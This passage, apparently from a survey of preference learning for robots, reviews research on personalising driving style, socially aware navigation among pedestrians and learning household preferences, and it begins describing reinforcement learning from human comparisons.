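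People can also set the driving style themselves. *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* cites earlier findings that users settle on stable preferences when they have an intuitive interface for adjusting a car's driving. Letting people adjust the style directly takes fewer questions, but it works only for features they can understand and name.

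### Personalised end-to-end models

Many recent driving systems are end-to-end models, in which one neural network turns camera images into a planned path or control commands. Such a network has no short list of weights to adjust, so researchers personalise it by giving it a description of the driver or the desired style.

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected questionnaires and simulated driving from 30 people, who each drove through 20 scenarios. The researchers trained one network to summarise a person's questionnaire and another to summarise their driving, so that the two summaries were similar for the same person and different for different people. The driving model receives the questionnaire summary and learns by reinforcement to adjust its planned speed and steering slightly, earning a higher reward the more it drives like that person. The researchers inferred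 each person's preferences from how that person drives. In user studies, people could recognise the model's behaviour as each driver's own style. This shows that the model can imitate drivers, but not that they would choose to ride that way as passengers.

*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) relies even more directly on imitation. Its benchmark, Person2Drive, collects driving data from individuals in simulation and scores a model by the statistical distance between its driving and theirs. By this measure, a car that drove more cautiously than its owner would lose points even if the owner preferred to ride that way.

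Other datasets label the style of a drive without asking the driver. Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *StyleDrive*, labelled nearly 30,000 real driving scenes as aggressive, normal or conservative. One set of labels came from rules about features such as speed and distance from other vehicles, and the other from a vision-language model that judged video of the scene. A scene was labelled aggressive if either source gave it that label, but conservative only if both did. People checked the difficult cases. The labels are only a proxy for preference, because they describe how a drive looked and not whether a passenger liked it. The benchmark separates taste from safety by adjusting its scores for comfort and similar qualities to the requested style while scoring safety the same way for every style.

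### Telling the car how to drive

Speech lets a passenger change the style during a journey. *Drive My Way* accepts instructions such as "I'm in a rush" as well as a driver profile. During training, a large language model converts the instruction and a description of the scene into weights for

R = w_s × safety + w_e × efficiency + w_c × comfort

It also sets a preferred speed and limits on acceleration and steering. An instruction that implies an aggressive style raises w_e and the preferred speed. The researchers supplied the instructions, and the system treats the language model's guess about their meaning as the passenger's preference. The instruction can also change w_s and the minimum time to collision that the safety reward requires. Part of the safety requirement therefore depends on the instruction, unlike in StyleDrive, so such a car would need a separate safety limit that no instruction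 could change.

Researchers have tested spoken preferences with people in real cars only on a small scale. *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024) reports trials in a Lexus on a test track, using instructions that varied in how directly they stated what the person wanted. The only traffic in its acceleration and lane-change tests was a lead car that started 30 metres ahead. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that also handles indirect requests, but it translates them into just three styles of lane change and was tested virtually.

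Real passengers may not talk like the instructions in training data. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) compared what one passenger said during real drives with the Google Maps prompts for the same 87 manoeuvres. For nearly 44% of the manoeuvres, the passenger used expressions such as "right here", which a car can interpret only if it knows what the speaker is looking at. These instructions concerned where to go, so they are only indirect evidence about how passengers ask for a different driving style. For the doScenes dataset, which *Vision and Language* (2026) uses to test a driving model, annotators looked at recorded drives and wrote what a passenger might have said to cause the car's movement. Someone who already knows what the car did can write a clearer instruction than a passenger who is still deciding.

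### Ratings from people outside the car

The most widely used human judgements of driving come from people who never ride in the car. Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, released a set of 4,021 difficult driving scenes, with human ratings for the 1,984 reserved for validation and testing. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes how trained raters pick three contrasting trajectories for a scene from a set of candidates. Each trajectory starts at 10 points, and the raters give it a final score from 0 to 10 after judging it on five dimensions. A driving model's rater feedback score depends on how closely its planned path resembles the rated ones, with more credit for resembling a highly rated path.

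The usual alternative to rater scores is to measure how far a plan departs from what the human driver did, which penalises a good plan for being different. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore presents the rater score as closer to human preferences than distance from the recorded drive. But that score reflects the preferences of raters who see trajectories drawn on a display and don't feel the acceleration or jerk. Because the candidates deliberately include unsafe paths, a high score also partly reflects safe driving rather than a pleasant style.

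Averaging also removes the differences that personalisation depends on. If half the passengers would rate a quick lane change 9 and a slow one 5, and the other half would do the reverse, both lane changes average 7. The overall score is itself an average across eleven scene categories, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), which lists recent systems at 7.84 and 7.86. *NoRD* (2026) lists another at 7.99. Any of these systems could be the best choice for a particular passenger.

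## Moving among people by learning from crowds

Socially aware navigation is the problem of reaching a destination among bystanders in a way they find acceptable. A passenger can tell a car how to drive, but the people a delivery robot meets in a corridor did not ask for it and will be gone in a few seconds. They rarely demonstrate anything or answer questions, so the robot mostly has to learn from them by watching how they walk.

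To move acceptably among people, a robot must not hit anyone. It should also be comfortable to be near and follow local custom, such as keeping to the right. A robot that rushes past someone's elbow can make them uncomfortable even if it never touches them. Suppose two people stand talking in a hallway, two metres apart. A robot that drives between them stays a metre from each, while going around them takes longer and brings it within 80 centimetres of someone's back. A planner that considers only travel time and clearance will drive between them, even though it is rude to drive through a conversation.

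### The freezing robot problem

A robot has to be able to move through a crowd before its manners matter. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described how a robot can get stuck when it predicts each pedestrian's path separately and then looks for a route that avoids all of them. Predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, so the areas where somebody might be keep growing. In a dense crowd they cover every way forward, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours, even though people walk through the same crowd without trouble.

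Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions would hardly help. Suppose two people walk side by side towards the robot and fill the corridor. Even a perfect forecast of where they would walk if the robot weren't there shows a blocked corridor, because it leaves out that they will move over when they see the robot coming. People in a crowd make room for each other, which Trautman and Krause call joint collision avoidance, and a robot has to count on them to make some room for it too.

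Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, built this into a single prediction for everybody, including the robot:

P(all paths) ∝ ψ × P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × P(person 2's path) × …

Each separate prediction is based on how that agent has moved so far. The factor ψ falls towards zero when any two paths come close together at the same moment. Suppose an oncoming pedestrian, considered alone, has an 80% chance of walking straight on and a 20% chance of moving over. If the robot drives on, ψ is 0.05 if the pedestrian walks straight on and 0.9 if they move over. Multiplying each probability by ψ gives 0.04 and 0.18, so the probability that the pedestrian moves over becomes 0.18 / 0.22, or 82%. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths and follows its own path in that combination.

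Trautman and colleagues tested this at lunchtime in a university cafeteria, where a robot had to cross six metres of floor among unscripted customers. They completed 488 runs over about three months. An operator stopped the robot, and the run counted as unsafe, if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. A planner that predicted each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs. The cooperative planner was unsafe in 28% of its 89 runs, and a version that also considered several possible destinations for each person was unsafe in 19% of its 108 runs. The planner that predicted people separately tended to creep along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid contact.

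A third kind of planner drove straight at its goal and slowed or stopped to avoid collisions. It was always safe, but could not get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. Human operators with a joystick did better than every planner at every density. The operator walking near the robot and the warning signs on the doors probably influenced the crowd, so the absolute rates are unreliable, though all the planners had the same help.

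The cooperative planner relies on people to cooperate with the robot. In the more cautious *Frozone* (2020), the robot predicts where it would be likely to freeze and steers away from that area. This reduces freezing in moderately dense crowds, but cannot prevent it altogether unless people cooperate.

### Learning from recorded walking

The factor ψ keeps people apart but doesn't capture their other preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate those from recordings of pedestrians. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) assumes that people walk efficiently towards a destination, and uses the maximum-entropy method to learn how strongly they avoid different features of their surroundings. The learned preferences can carry over to buildings without recordings of pedestrians. The robot then plans a path that balances its own travel time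 against getting in people's way.

*Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments* (Henry, Vollmer and colleagues, 2010) described each step of a path using features such as its length, the density of the crowd there, and the speed and direction of nearby people relative to the walker. A walker sees only part of a crowd, so the method assumes that people replan as they go, and it estimates the density and flow beyond the robot's view. It learned to prefer walking with the flow to walking against it. Over six runs, its paths were on average over a third closer to those of simulated pedestrians than the shortest route was. But the training data came from the same crowd simulator, so the robot may have learned the simulator's rules instead of people's habits.

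Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined learned costs with joint prediction. Their model scores the trajectories of everyone in an encounter together, using five features:

- travel time
- squared speed
- squared acceleration
- closeness to other people, as one divided by the squared distance
- closeness to walls and other obstacles, measured in the same way

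A second spent half a metre from somebody therefore carries the same penalty as four seconds spent a metre away. As in the noisily rational model, the probability of a joint trajectory falls exponentially as its total penalty rises.

The robot has to treat passing on the left and passing on the right as separate options, because averaging them can cause a collision, as in policy blending. Kretzschmar and colleagues sort joint trajectories into classes. Two trajectories belong to the same class if one can be bent smoothly into the other without anybody hitting anything. The program identifies the class by tracking the line between two people as they pass each other. The line turns one way if they pass on the right and the other way if they pass on the left. A second set of weights gives each class a probability, based on the side of passing, the cost of the best trajectory in the class and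 the number of groups that somebody walks through.

That last feature deals with the two people talking in the hallway. Suppose the best path through the gap costs 2 and the best path round costs 3. The model then gives the gap a probability of 73%. If splitting a group adds a cost of 3, the gap costs 5 and its probability drops to 12%. However, the robot has to recognise that the two people belong together, and it needs recordings of people walking round groups. One of the two sets of recordings came from four people who memorised newspaper articles at numbered spots and changed places at a signal. This setup produced many near-collisions but would teach a robot little about interrupting conversations.

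Kretzschmar and colleagues asked ten people to watch animated trajectories and judge whether each came from humans or a program. The judges took 79% of the real trajectories for human, compared with 68% of those from the team's model and 35% of those from the social forces model, an older method in which pedestrians attract and repel one another like particles. This is good evidence that the team's model imitates walking well, but weaker evidence that people would find a robot using it polite, since the judges only watched moving shapes and nothing was approaching them.

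The researchers also replaced one person in recorded hallway encounters with a simulated robot. A conventional planner that kept 0.8 metres from people's predicted positions was stuck 60% of the time. With a margin of 0.2 metres, it kept moving but came within 0.16 metres of someone. The learned model never got stuck, and its closest approach to anyone averaged 0.34 metres across the ten scenarios. But the recorded pedestrians had already made room for a human and could not react to the robot. In a separate trial, a real robotic wheelchair got past two people who at first blocked a hallway, and in another it gave way when a pedestrian insisted on the side it had planned to use.

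There can be too many classes to consider them all. If a robot can pass each of ten people on either side, there are 1,024 combinations, so the program considers only the most promising ones. The model also assumes that everyone is trying to let everyone else through, which Kretzschmar and colleagues say would be wrong in an evacuation.

### Writing the rules down, or driving the robot

Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, doubted the value of matching recorded walking so closely. The same person's speed and distance from others vary from one run to the next, so the learned features may not carry over to a new place. They argued that it is easier to say what a robot should not do.

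The reward function contains hand-written penalties. For example, a robot learns to keep right because it loses reward when an oncoming person is between one and four metres ahead and up to two metres to its right. Similar penalty zones cover crossing and overtaking. Simulated agents then learn by trial and error to reach their goals quickly without collisions. The zones don't have to be exact, because they only need to make the robot prefer one of two otherwise equally good ways of passing.

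Without these penalties, the agents developed customs that were not quite the same as human ones. They mostly passed on the right but also tended to overtake on the right. With the penalties for right-hand traffic, when two agents met, they followed the rule in 98% of passing encounters, 85% of crossings and 83% of overtakings. Their delay compared with driving straight to the goal rose from 0.27 to 0.31 seconds. Mirror-image penalties produced left-hand traffic, so a designer can change the custom without recording a new crowd.

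Chen and colleagues then sent a robot on ten trips through a busy university building at walking pace. About ten people a minute came within two metres of it, and the safety driver never had to intervene. The researchers themselves, rather than the people it passed, judged that it generally respected social norms. These rules did not cover groups of people walking together, which the researchers left to future work, so they would not have kept the robot out of the conversation in the hallway.

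A person can show a robot such things by driving it, without writing them down. *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known collection of such demonstrations. Four people, including two of the researchers, steered a four-legged robot and a wheeled one around the University of Texas campus in Austin for 8.7 hours and 25 miles, indoors and outdoors, including near the stadium on football days. Of the 138 trajectories, 38 pass a group in conversation, but only six cross a queue.

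Karnan and colleagues trained a policy to copy the drivers, then had 14 people meet a robot running it indoors, once while standing in its way and once while walking towards it. On a five-point scale, participants gave it 4.39 for social compliance and 4.71 for how safe they felt, compared with 2.86 and 2.89 for a standard navigation program. Both differences were highly significant, but the standard program isn't designed to be considerate, and meeting one person is much simpler than most of the situations in SCAND.

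The dataset also reflects the habits of people in one city, and Karnan and colleagues warn that a robot trained on it may keep to the right and overtake on the left wherever it goes. It is not large by machine learning standards either. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) concludes that no existing dataset fully supports training a complete policy by deep reinforcement learning, because real recordings contain too few kinds of encounter and synthetic ones are not realistic enough.

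### Should a robot walk like a person?

Training a robot on recordings of pedestrians assumes that how people treat each other is evidence of how they want a robot to treat them. The similar assumption that people want a car to drive as they do was wrong for many passengers, who preferred a more cautious style than their own.

An experiment on walking by Kirby and colleagues, which Henry and colleagues cite, gives this some support. People clearly preferred a robot that moved in a more human-like way. But that robot was accompanying one person, and people may want different things from a companion than from a robot passing by. Henry and colleagues add that human-like motion should be easier to predict. This is plausible, and it would matter most in a crowd, where everyone has to guess what the others will do.

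The cafeteria trial gives reasons for doubt. In crowds of more than 0.3 people per square metre, customers hardly noticed Trautman and colleagues' first robot, a low machine with a camera and a laptop on top, and people can't make room for a robot they haven't seen. The researchers gave it a torso, a head and a sun hat, and customers responded well. But one customer noticed that the robot turned on the spot to look for a way out when blocked, and kept stepping in front of it, which few people would do to a stranger.

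Kretzschmar and colleagues accept that copying pedestrians is sometimes undesirable, and their method can also learn from someone steering the robot. The robot then learns the driver's preferences rather than the pedestrians'. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues had thirteen participants in an office hallway push on a robot's force-sensitive shell to show how they wanted it to pass them, and the robot learned its reward from the pushes. Of the three sources, this gives the most direct evidence of what pedestrians want, but it requires people to stop and teach. A robot could start with reward weights from such a study and use recorded walking mainly to predict what pedestrians will do, which recordings show directly.

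### Measuring good behaviour

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) sets out eight principles for a socially navigating robot. The robot should be safe, comfortable to be around, polite, socially competent and legible (people can tell what it is about to do). It should also understand the others around it, act proactively and respond to context. The paper proposes a common framework of metrics so that researchers can compare results from different robots, simulators and datasets.

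A robot can do well on what sensors measure, such as collisions, distances and travel times, and still annoy people, because politeness is largely a matter of opinion. In the hallway example, the path through the conversation is faster than the polite one and stays further from the nearest person. The always-safe planner in the cafeteria had a perfect safety record, yet Trautman and colleagues observed that a robot standing completely still is hard to understand, since people can't tell whether it is waiting or switched off.

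Scoring a robot by its distance from a human demonstration penalises good alternatives, as it does with cars. Karnan and colleagues trained a program to tell two SCAND drivers apart on the same route, and it was right 74% of the time from ten seconds of data. They concluded that there is more than one acceptable way to drive. (The program also saw the joystick commands, so it may have picked up differences in handling that no bystander would care about.)

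Vision-language models might help with the parts of the problem that depend on context, such as recognising a conversation. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang et al., 2025) tested whether these models understand crowded scenes, using 60 scenes from SCAND. Each scene lasted 2.5 seconds, and the average number of people in a scene was 6.65. The test had 4,968 multiple-choice questions about where people were, how they were moving and whether they were interacting with the robot. At least five people answered the questions for each scene.

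Because people often disagreed, a model's score on a question is the share of people who gave the same answer as the model. A second score divides this by the share who gave the most common answer. If three out of five people think a pedestrian is giving way to the robot, a model that gives the same answer scores 0.6 on the first measure and 1 on the second, while one that gives the other two people's answer scores 0.4 and 0.67.

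Every model tested, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, did worse than both the most common human answer and a simple rule-based program, even though the researchers had numbered each pedestrian and supplied an overhead map of the scene. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the ranking may no longer hold. Munje and colleagues also considered the reasoning models too slow to steer a robot in real time.

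A model that answers such questions correctly might still navigate badly. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that most datasets test whether a model can interpret a scene, whereas a robot has to turn its interpretation into movement while people react to it. Simulators can test this, but the survey finds they mainly score navigation outcomes and do not check whether a model's social explanations match what the robot does. It describes the Social Navigation Protocol, in which people rate a robot's behaviour, as one of the few real-world benchmarks.

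## Personal preferences in household tasks

A robot can put all the shopping on shelves without breaking anything and still put items in the wrong place, because the right place depends on whose kitchen it is. If one person keeps the coffee beside the tea and another keeps it beside the flour, a robot that always puts it with the tea will misplace it in the second kitchen. Most people would agree that a robot should not drive between people who are talking, but they don't agree on where coffee goes.

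In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) tested how well common sense alone predicts where people want their belongings put. They wrote 96 tidying problems, each with its own way of sorting objects into two to five places. A language model that knew nothing about the owner's preferences chose sensible places, but only 45.6% of the objects went where the owner wanted them.

People have preferences about outcomes, such as where things go, about motion, such as how close a cup may pass to a laptop, and about the interaction itself, such as how fast the robot moves and how much it talks. A robot can learn preferences about outcomes by looking at a shelf the owner has already arranged. The shelf does not show how the things got there, so to learn preferences about motion, the robot needs someone to demonstrate a movement or react to one. It can simply ask people how fast it should move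 and how much it should talk.

### Filling the gaps with other people's choices

A half-full shelf shows where some things belong, but not where to put something new. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, filled such gaps with collaborative filtering, a method that shops and film services use for recommendations. They asked 1,284 people online whether they would keep particular pairs of groceries on the same shelf, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Each person rated about 30 of the 179 pairs. The program predicts the missing ratings with

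rating = μ + b_pair + b_person + s·t

Here μ is the average of all the ratings, b_pair is how popular the pair is, and b_person is how readily this person groups things together. The last term captures individual taste by combining three numbers that describe the pair, s, with three that describe the person, t. The program learns all of them from the known ratings.

Suppose μ is 0.38, pasta and tomato sauce have a b_pair of 0.10, and Ann and Ben both have a b_person of zero. If s·t is 0.40 for Ann and −0.30 for Ben, the prediction is 0.88 for Ann and 0.18 for Ben, so the robot keeps the pasta and sauce together for Ann and apart for Ben. The average of the two predictions is 0.53, which is close to undecided and fits neither person.

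Nobody tells the program what the numbers in s and t mean. The pairs it found most similar to pasta and tomato sauce included pancakes with maple syrup, and cereal with honey, so it had apparently learned that some people store things together if they use them together. A robot that sees pancake mix beside the syrup can guess that the tomato sauce goes beside the pasta.

Given 12 of a person's ratings, the program predicted 65% of the others exactly, compared with 50% for a program that used everyone's average. A second step divides the objects among the available shelves to satisfy as many predicted preferences as possible. Abdo and colleagues tested this on 15 people's arrangements of 17 groceries. When they removed one item, the program put it on the wrong shelf 19% of the time, compared with 36% using average tastes. When they removed ten, it misplaced 41% of them, compared with 54% using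 average tastes. With 12 items missing, average tastes worked better, because too little of the person's own arrangement was left to learn from.

The task is hard for people too. When fifteen other people tried to place the items missing from strangers' shelves, they misplaced 7% when two were missing and 33% when ten were. In a trial with a real robot, the robot saw 15 items already on the shelves and had to put away two more. The program chose the right shelf for 82% of the objects.

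Some of the error comes from the owners. Abdo and colleagues asked 16 people to rate every pair of 11 objects, then showed each person an arrangement based on their own answers. Only five accepted it unchanged, and on average people moved two objects. Their ratings were often inconsistent, so even a complete set did not always produce an arrangement they liked.

To set a table the way someone likes, a robot needs to know exactly where each object goes, as well as which objects belong together. For *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) collected arrangements from 75 people in a browser-based simulator and trained a neural network to compress each person's style into a short list of numbers. On the dining table, these numbers separated left-handed from right-handed people. The network could place a missing fork within 1.2 cm, on average, of where the person had put it, while the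 average position of other people's forks was off by 15 cm. For the plate, the average position was slightly more accurate than the network's prediction (off by 1.6 cm rather than 2.0 cm), presumably because people largely agree about where a plate goes.

### Summarising examples as a rule

Some methods for learning household preferences need data from many people. Wu and colleagues' robot, TidyBot, needs only a few examples from its owner, because it uses a language model that already contains general knowledge about objects. For example, if the owner says that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while dark purple and black shirts go in the closet, the model summarises this as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. It then applies the rule to things the owner never mentioned, such as navy socks.

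On the 96 written problems, this method put 91.2% of new objects in the right place. The same model placed 78.5% correctly when given the same examples without the summary, and 97.5% when a person wrote the summary, so most of the method's errors came from poor summaries.

The rule also made objects easier for the robot to recognise, because it only had to tell light clothes from dark ones. Its image classifier was right 95.5% of the time when choosing among the rule's categories, compared with 70.7% when choosing among the names of all the objects in the room.

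In eight real scenes, TidyBot put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. The language model chose the right place for every object that the cameras located, so the failures came from seeing and handling the objects. The model was a version of GPT-3, which newer models have long since surpassed, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The benchmark also suited the method, because Wu and colleagues wrote the preferences themselves, using criteria such as category or function, so there was usually a short rule to find. In their survey, 40 people preferred TidyBot's placements 46.9% of the time and the best rival method's 19.1% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases. But they were judging how well the placements matched someone else's listed preferences. People's actual preferences may be less orderly, as the inconsistent answers in Abdo and colleagues' study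 suggest.

### Improving the robot's path a little at a time

Preferences about motion are harder to put into examples, because few people can demonstrate an ideal path for an arm with seven joints. In coactive learning, the robot proposes a path, the person only has to offer a slightly better one, and the robot adjusts its feature weights and tries again. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to a robot at a supermarket checkout. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) extended it to household chores.

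The robot samples possible paths, ranks them by its current weights and shows the best ones on a screen. The person can click on a path that is better than the top one or move the arm to correct a single point along the way. The robot then updates its weights using a rule called the preference perceptron:

θ ← θ + Φ(improved) − Φ(proposed)

This is the all-at-once rule for physical pushes with a learning rate of 1.

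The method comes with a guarantee about regret. It assumes that the person's improvements close, on average, at least a fraction α of the gap in reward between the proposed path and the best one. If the proposed path is worth 4 to the person and the best possible path is worth 10, an α of 0.2 means that the correction has to be worth at least 5.2 on average. Any shortfall in round t goes into a term ξₜ. After T rounds, the expected average regret is at most

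2C‖θ*‖ / (α√T) + (1/αT) Σ ξₜ

where θ* is the person's true weights and C is the greatest possible length of the feature vector Φ. If there is no shortfall, four times as many rounds halve the bound. If the person's corrections fall short by 0.1 on average, the second term stays at 0.5 however long they keep teaching.

The proof first bounds the total improvement the person makes. Each update adds the difference between the improved and proposed features to θ, so after T rounds θ*·θ equals that total, measured by the person's own standards. The robot always proposes the path that its current weights rate highest, so each update points away from those weights or at right angles to them, and the length of θ never exceeds 2C√T. Since θ*·θ cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, the total improvement is at most 2C√T‖θ*‖. The regret in each round is at most the sum of the improvement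 and the shortfall, divided by α, and averaging over the T rounds gives the bound.

The guarantee also holds only if the person's true reward is a weighted sum of the robot's features. In practice, the robot picks the best path from a sample. Someone who moves the arm by hand may create a path outside that sample that scores even higher under the current weights, and the proof does not cover that case.

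Jain and colleagues tested the method on paths that experts had rated from 1 to 5. The table gives the rating of the robot's top choice as a share of the best rating available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback:

| Method | Checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Coactive learning | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Treating every correction as ideal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Avoiding collisions only | 0.40 | 0.38 |

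Treating corrections as ideal did badly because the robot collected contradictory examples of the supposedly best path. Coactive learning carried over to new tasks with the help of features that describe objects by attributes such as "liquid", "fragile" and "electronic", so what the robot learns from moving water near a laptop also applies to coffee near a phone. The researchers supplied these attributes by hand, however.

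Five students then trained a real robot on ten checkout tasks each. Each task took them 5.5 minutes on average, with about three clicks and two corrections made by moving the arm by hand. They relied more on moving the arm when the task was difficult. Two other people trained a second robot on household tasks. The students' ratings of their own results differed from their ratings of each other's by an average of 0.6 points out of 5, which Jain and colleagues took as a sign that preferences varied slightly. But two of the five rated the others' results above their own, so the difference is poor evidence of personal taste.

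### Generalising from a complaint

People often say what is wrong with a movement instead of correcting it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method from MIT and New York University that uses such complaints to revise the robot's list of features. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee across a table and the person types, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then edits the list in three steps:

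1. It checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it adds a new one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes the code to measure it.
2. It works out a broader reason for the complaint and widens features to match. Distance from the laptop becomes distance from any electronic device.
3. It removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

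The robot uses language to identify what matters and separately learns how much weight to give each factor from demonstrations, using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In Chu (2026), *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*, Nathan Dennler, one of the researchers, explains that language models can generalize from laptops to phones because they were trained on so many accounts of people ruining devices with liquid.

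The researchers first tested FLEX on a simulated robot moving around a grid. In the table, 1 is the best possible reward and 0 the worst:

| Method | Feature missing | Feature too narrow | Feature irrelevant | All three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Only removes features from a long list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
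| Asks the language model for a new list in one go | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

A simulated arm then received five corrections in a row, and the objects on the table changed each time. FLEX learned the reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

Twelve people, five of them new to robots, also typed corrections for FLEX and two of its rivals. They watched the arm in simulation because some of the rival methods made it move erratically. Participants rated FLEX significantly better than both rivals at understanding what they meant. They also rated it better at performing the task and avoiding unintended effects than the method that only adds features. Differences in ease of use were not significant. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real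 arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward.

These experiments all tested preferences that most people share. The researchers told participants which preferences to hold, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, a candle away from paper or a bowling ball away from glass. They acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. Someone who worries about a new laptop but not about an old phone would have to correct the robot again. FLEX also doesn't use what a complaint implies about the weights, so "stay *even further* away from the laptop" does not by itself increase the distance.

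### Are people more satisfied?

*Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (Canal, Torras and Alenyà, 2021) examines whether people notice and like it when a robot follows their stated preferences. Thirty able-bodied adults took part in three tasks, in which robot arms brought a spoon to their mouth, fitted a shoe and helped them into a jacket. Before each task, they chose the robot's speed, how often it should speak and one setting specific to the task. For feeding, this was how close the robot should come. For the shoe and the jacket, it was how far they could move a foot or an arm, and they could pretend to be injured.

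Each person did every task twice. In two of the three tasks, the robot followed their preferences in one run and used deliberately different settings in the other. In the remaining task, a control, it ignored their preferences both times. Participants correctly identified when the robot had followed their preferences 72% of the time, counting "not sure" as the correct answer for the control task. Guessing would have been right about a third of the time. Participants also agreed more strongly that following their preferences made the interaction more pleasant in the tasks where the robot had done so (4.02 out of 5) than in the control task (3.27).

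This is weaker support for personalisation than it seems. Participants knew what the study was about, and the question assumed that the robot had used their preferences at some point. The alternative was a robot set to do something other than what they had asked for, so the study may be better evidence that people dislike the wrong settings than that they prefer personal settings to sensible defaults.

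Kapelyukh and Johns asked eight people to score the tidiness of arrangements from 0 to 10 by their own standards. Personalised dining tables averaged 9.1, compared with 7.0 for tables arranged for general tidiness, and desks averaged 8.9 compared with 7.8. Everyone ranked the personalised version higher. Some preferred the network's version to their own because it straightened objects they had placed carelessly. But the group was small, and they only looked at scenes on a screen.

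Canal and colleagues cite some evidence from longer use, a two-month trial by Lee and colleagues (2012) of a robot that delivered snacks and remembered people's favourites. Personalisation improved people's rapport with the robot and made them more cooperative.

### Changing tastes and shared homes

Coactive learning assumes that the true weights stay the same. The perceptron adds every correction to a running total, so people who change their minds have to offset their earlier corrections. If ten corrections of 0.3 each have raised a weight from 0 to 3, it takes ten equal corrections in the opposite direction to bring it back to 0.

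A robot that learns from the current state of a shelf can adapt faster. Abdo and colleagues' program can infer a new person's preferences in 10 to 20 milliseconds, so it can start over whenever the shelf changes. When they moved the coffee from the tea shelf to the flour shelf, the program also assigned the sugar and the cake mix to separate shelves. But adapting this readily can mislead the robot, because a jar may be on the wrong shelf only because its owner was in a hurry or someone else put it there.

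None of these studies tested a household whose members disagree. Each method learns one set of preferences, so a robot that watched a shared kitchen would treat the family as one person. Averaging their preferences could be worse than following one person's. When Kapelyukh and Johns replaced each person's style with a neutral one, the average score for tidying a familiar scene fell from 8.76 to 3.63. A compromise between a left-handed and a right-handed person might similarly produce a table setting that neither likes.

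Disagreements about how a robot should interact with people are easier to settle than disagreements about how it should arrange a shared shelf. A robot that knows whom it is helping can move slowly for one person and quickly for another, but the shelf can have only one arrangement at a time. Jain and colleagues suggest extending coactive learning to satisfy a group of users, but leave this to future work.

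## Training control policies from comparisons

Coactive learning needs a designer's list of features and a program that can find a good path for any set of weights. Neither is easy to supply for a backflip. The Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has no arm for a teacher to guide, and a person steering its joints by hand would almost certainly make it fall. But someone who watches two attempts can usually tell which came closer to a flip, because they only have to recognise a good result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such judgements to train policies without hand-written features.

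### The training loop

The method uses two kinds of neural network. The policy network chooses the robot's actions, and the reward network gives each moment of behaviour a score. Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward network currently predicts.
2. The program takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the recordings and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. Each usable answer is a label.
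3. The program adjusts the reward network to predict all the labels collected so far.

To predict which clip a person will pick, the program adds up the network's scores along each clip and puts the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. It then trains the network to minimise the cross-entropy, which for a single answer is minus the logarithm of the probability predicted for that answer. If the totals are 3 and 2, the first clip has a predicted 73% chance of being picked. The cross-entropy is 0.31 if the person picks that clip and 1.31 if they pick the other.

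Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so the loss on a single answer can't exceed 3.0. The assumption also allows for mistakes people make no matter how obvious the better clip is, which the noisily rational model alone does not.

The program trains three reward networks on different samples of the labels and averages their scores. It requests labels for the pairs on which the networks disagree most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

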